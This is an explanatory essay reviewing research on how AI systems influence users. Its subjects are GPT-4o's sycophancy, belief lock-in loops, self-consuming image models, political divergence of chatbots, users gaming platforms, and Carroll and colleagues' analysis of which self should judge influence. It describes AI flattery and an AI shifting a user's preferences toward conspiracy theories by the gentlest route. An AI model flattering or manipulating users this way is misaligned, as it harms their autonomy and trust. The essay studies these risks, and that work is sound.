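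In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a longer horizon exposes delayed harms, such as the trust a site loses through clickbait. But it also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, since the system has time to make up for the effort of changing someone. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should therefore reduce flattery if people come to resent it, and increase it if they come to depend on it.

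The episode is good evidence that ratings from real people can reward behaviour that a developer doesn't want. It lasted only a few days, and OpenAI published no measurements of whether it changed anyone's views or habits.

### When the next model learns from changed users

Over several generations of models, people's views can enter the training data, come back to them in a chatbot's answers, and enter the data again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and tells an AI what they believe overall. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, which everyone treats as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier belief.

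Let $n$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group almost surely never reaches the truth if

$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, each unit of confidence that the AI passes on returns two steps later as $100 \times 0.11 \times 0.11 = 1.21$ units. This feedback grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so the new observations never correct early errors. With both weights at 0.09, only 0.81 units return, and the group converges on the truth.

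The theorem rules out an exactly correct estimate, but the group could still settle very close to the truth. It also assumes that people never notice they are hearing their own opinions. Having millions of users does not necessarily meet the theorem's condition, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. The agents had no new facts to consider, which made agreement easier than it would be outside the simulation.

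For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT models. Over about a year, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less diverse among people using GPT-4 and more diverse among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trend in diversity turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a loss after these switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Messages are also an indirect measure of belief, since someone can ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them.

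Tastes can get locked in too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study models that learn from whichever of their own outputs users choose to keep, while users come to like what they see. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's pictures are in style A and the rest are in style B. Users see two pictures at a time and keep one. If their taste follows what they have been seeing, they might pick A from a mixed pair with probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-2(2p-1)})$. The next model's share of A is then

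$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p)s$$

The first term covers pairs in which both pictures are A, and the second covers mixed pairs in which A wins.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pictures that users kept | 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 88% |
| Half from a fixed, evenly mixed collection | 60% | 57% | 55% | 54% | 53% |

In the first row, style A eventually takes over completely. If B had started with 60%, it would have won, although neither style is better. Wei and colleagues proved that a style with a large enough head start always wins when models learn only from the outputs that users keep. They also proved that mixing in enough outside data leads to a single end point wherever the process starts. A platform could use outside data to prevent the collapse, but by choosing that data it could also choose the end point, and so decide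 what people will like. Wei and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for choosing the data while preserving diversity.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a feedback loop that could make chatbots diverge even if no user changes their mind. People choose chatbots that suit their politics, and each chatbot then learns from its own users. This loop resembles the recommender that drives some readers away, whereas the other loops resemble the recommender that changes readers' interests.

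The paper draws on an earlier experiment for the first link. Among 1,884 American participants, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback based on opinion surveys. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. They asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The two models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of the questions, depending on the type of model. Some of these differences could be random variation between training runs, but the average difference leaned in the expected political direction every time.

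In a test with one small model, fully pooling the two audiences' feedback reduced the share of questions with different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. Nobody has yet tested the last step, in which users would notice the differences that feedback creates and sort themselves further. In a simulation of 5,000 users and four chatbots, divergence grew under some plausible assumptions but not under others.

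### When people influence the system

All these studies treat the system's influence on people as the problem. Designers of classifiers usually worry instead about people influencing the system, which they call gaming. Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork among British consultants who help websites rise in search results, and questions whether gaming separates good users from bad ones. *Rethinking Gaming* (Kozlowska, 2021), a summary of this work, recalls that the retailer J.C. Penney got irrelevant pages to link to its site in 2011, and that Google punished it by pushing it far down the results. Kozlowska also raises less clear cases, asking whether a site may trade links but not buy them, and whether a struggling small business should have more leeway than a large chain. Google publishes guidelines on such matters, so the company that runs the ranking also decides which tactics are acceptable.

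In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) looked at gaming from the users' side. They collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and analysed 718 of them closely. About 17% described attempts to control the algorithm. One user suggested writing "kale" instead of "kill", because the moderation system was suspending people for harmless jokes. Some posted screenshots of a politician's tweets to criticise him without spreading his message. Others were pleased to have muddled Twitter's advertising profile of them.

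Adaptation that doesn't raise the underlying quality can still make a decision more accurate. The "kale" trick fits the usual definition of gaming because it changes the decision without making the message less harmful, but the message was already harmless, so the trick corrects a mistake. Similarly, when a lender expected gaming, qualified borrowers had to raise their scores from 10 to 13 to be correctly approved.

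Burrell and colleagues don't defend every kind of control. They cite one user who complained that people were reporting role-play as real threats in order to get accounts suspended. They also cite legal scholars who describe the motives for gaming as ranging "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble", and who warn that some groups are less able to game systems than others. Burrell and colleagues conclude that platforms need a clearer account of which attempts at control are legitimate.

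Platforms have their own interests in where the line is drawn. Technology companies often cite the risk of gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret, but *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) describes services that sell help with gaming their own systems. The paper argues that companies can sell this help together with an explanation of the algorithm. A company that does this can't credibly object that gaming makes its rankings less accurate.

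### Which self should judge?

A natural test of a system's influence on a person is whether the person approves of it, but Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that the answer can depend on when we ask. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates each showing at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100.

Write $R_\theta(a)$ for the value of an action $a$ to someone with preferences $\theta$. If Bob's preferences are $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end, there are at least three ways to score what the AI does:

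$$U_{\text{before}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{during}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{after}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

Under the first score, the AI should never show Bob the theories. Under the second, it should show them if it has at least three steps, because two gains of 100 then outweigh the loss of 100 at the first step. Under the third, it should show them even if it has only one step, since Bob will be glad afterwards.

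If we add a gentler option, which is not in the original example, each of the three scores favours a different action. Suppose the AI has three days, and a day with no theories is worth 0. It could start with a mild video that Bob would rate −20 now and +60 as a believer, and which would convert him just as surely.

| What the AI shows over three days | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
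| Nothing | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| A mild video, then two days of full theories | −220 | **180** | 260 |
| Full theories every day | −300 | 100 | **300** |

Bob would initially choose no treatment, but once his preferences have changed he would choose the full treatment. If we score each moment by what he wants at that moment, the gentle route scores best because it changes his preferences with the least objection from him.

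Developers of real systems already make this choice, usually without discussing it. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender on long-run clicks is closest to using the second score, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Training a chatbot on ratings is closer to using the third, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

The first score is close to the proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a user's original opinion predicts. It would keep Bob a believer forever if he started as one, so it is less safe than it looks. It can also make someone miserable, as in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one, he hates it. An AI that serves his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

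Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing. This rule would be a reasonable default for a system that shouldn't change people, but it would severely limit a tutor or a therapist.

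### What a causal model can settle

We can't conclude from the numbers in Bob's case that the AI wronged him. Suppose instead that Bob is afraid of flying, and the AI can persuade him to do exercises that he dreads now but will be glad he did once the fear is gone. The preferences and scores could be identical, yet most people would approve of the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence can be objectionable in one story and desirable in another with the same mathematical structure.

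A more detailed causal model would distinguish the two stories. It could include what Bob believes, whether those beliefs are true, and whether he agreed to the treatment. Suppose his attitude moves by 10 points on some scale. With good enough data, the model might attribute 3 points to things that would have happened anyway, 5 to accurate information from the AI, and 2 to false claims. If we already think it is wrong to change people through false claims, we can object to that part of the change and test whether a new design removes it.

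The model can't provide that standard, because an arrow from "false claim" to "attitude" has the same form as one from "accurate information" to "attitude". It also doesn't determine what to compare the AI with. The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to represent how tastes would change naturally, and their 2024 paper uses an AI that does nothing. A real company might use a chronological feed. Each comparison can give a different estimate of how much the system changed people, and the choice between them depends partly on what we think people are entitled to expect.

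Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. A causal model might show that she changed her mind because the assistant had learned to soothe her worries about her health, which made her easier to satisfy. That would be a good reason for the assistant to keep following her first request. But if she changed her mind because the assistant had correctly told her that her latest test results were normal, refusing the burger would be much harder to justify, even though the assistant would still have caused the change.
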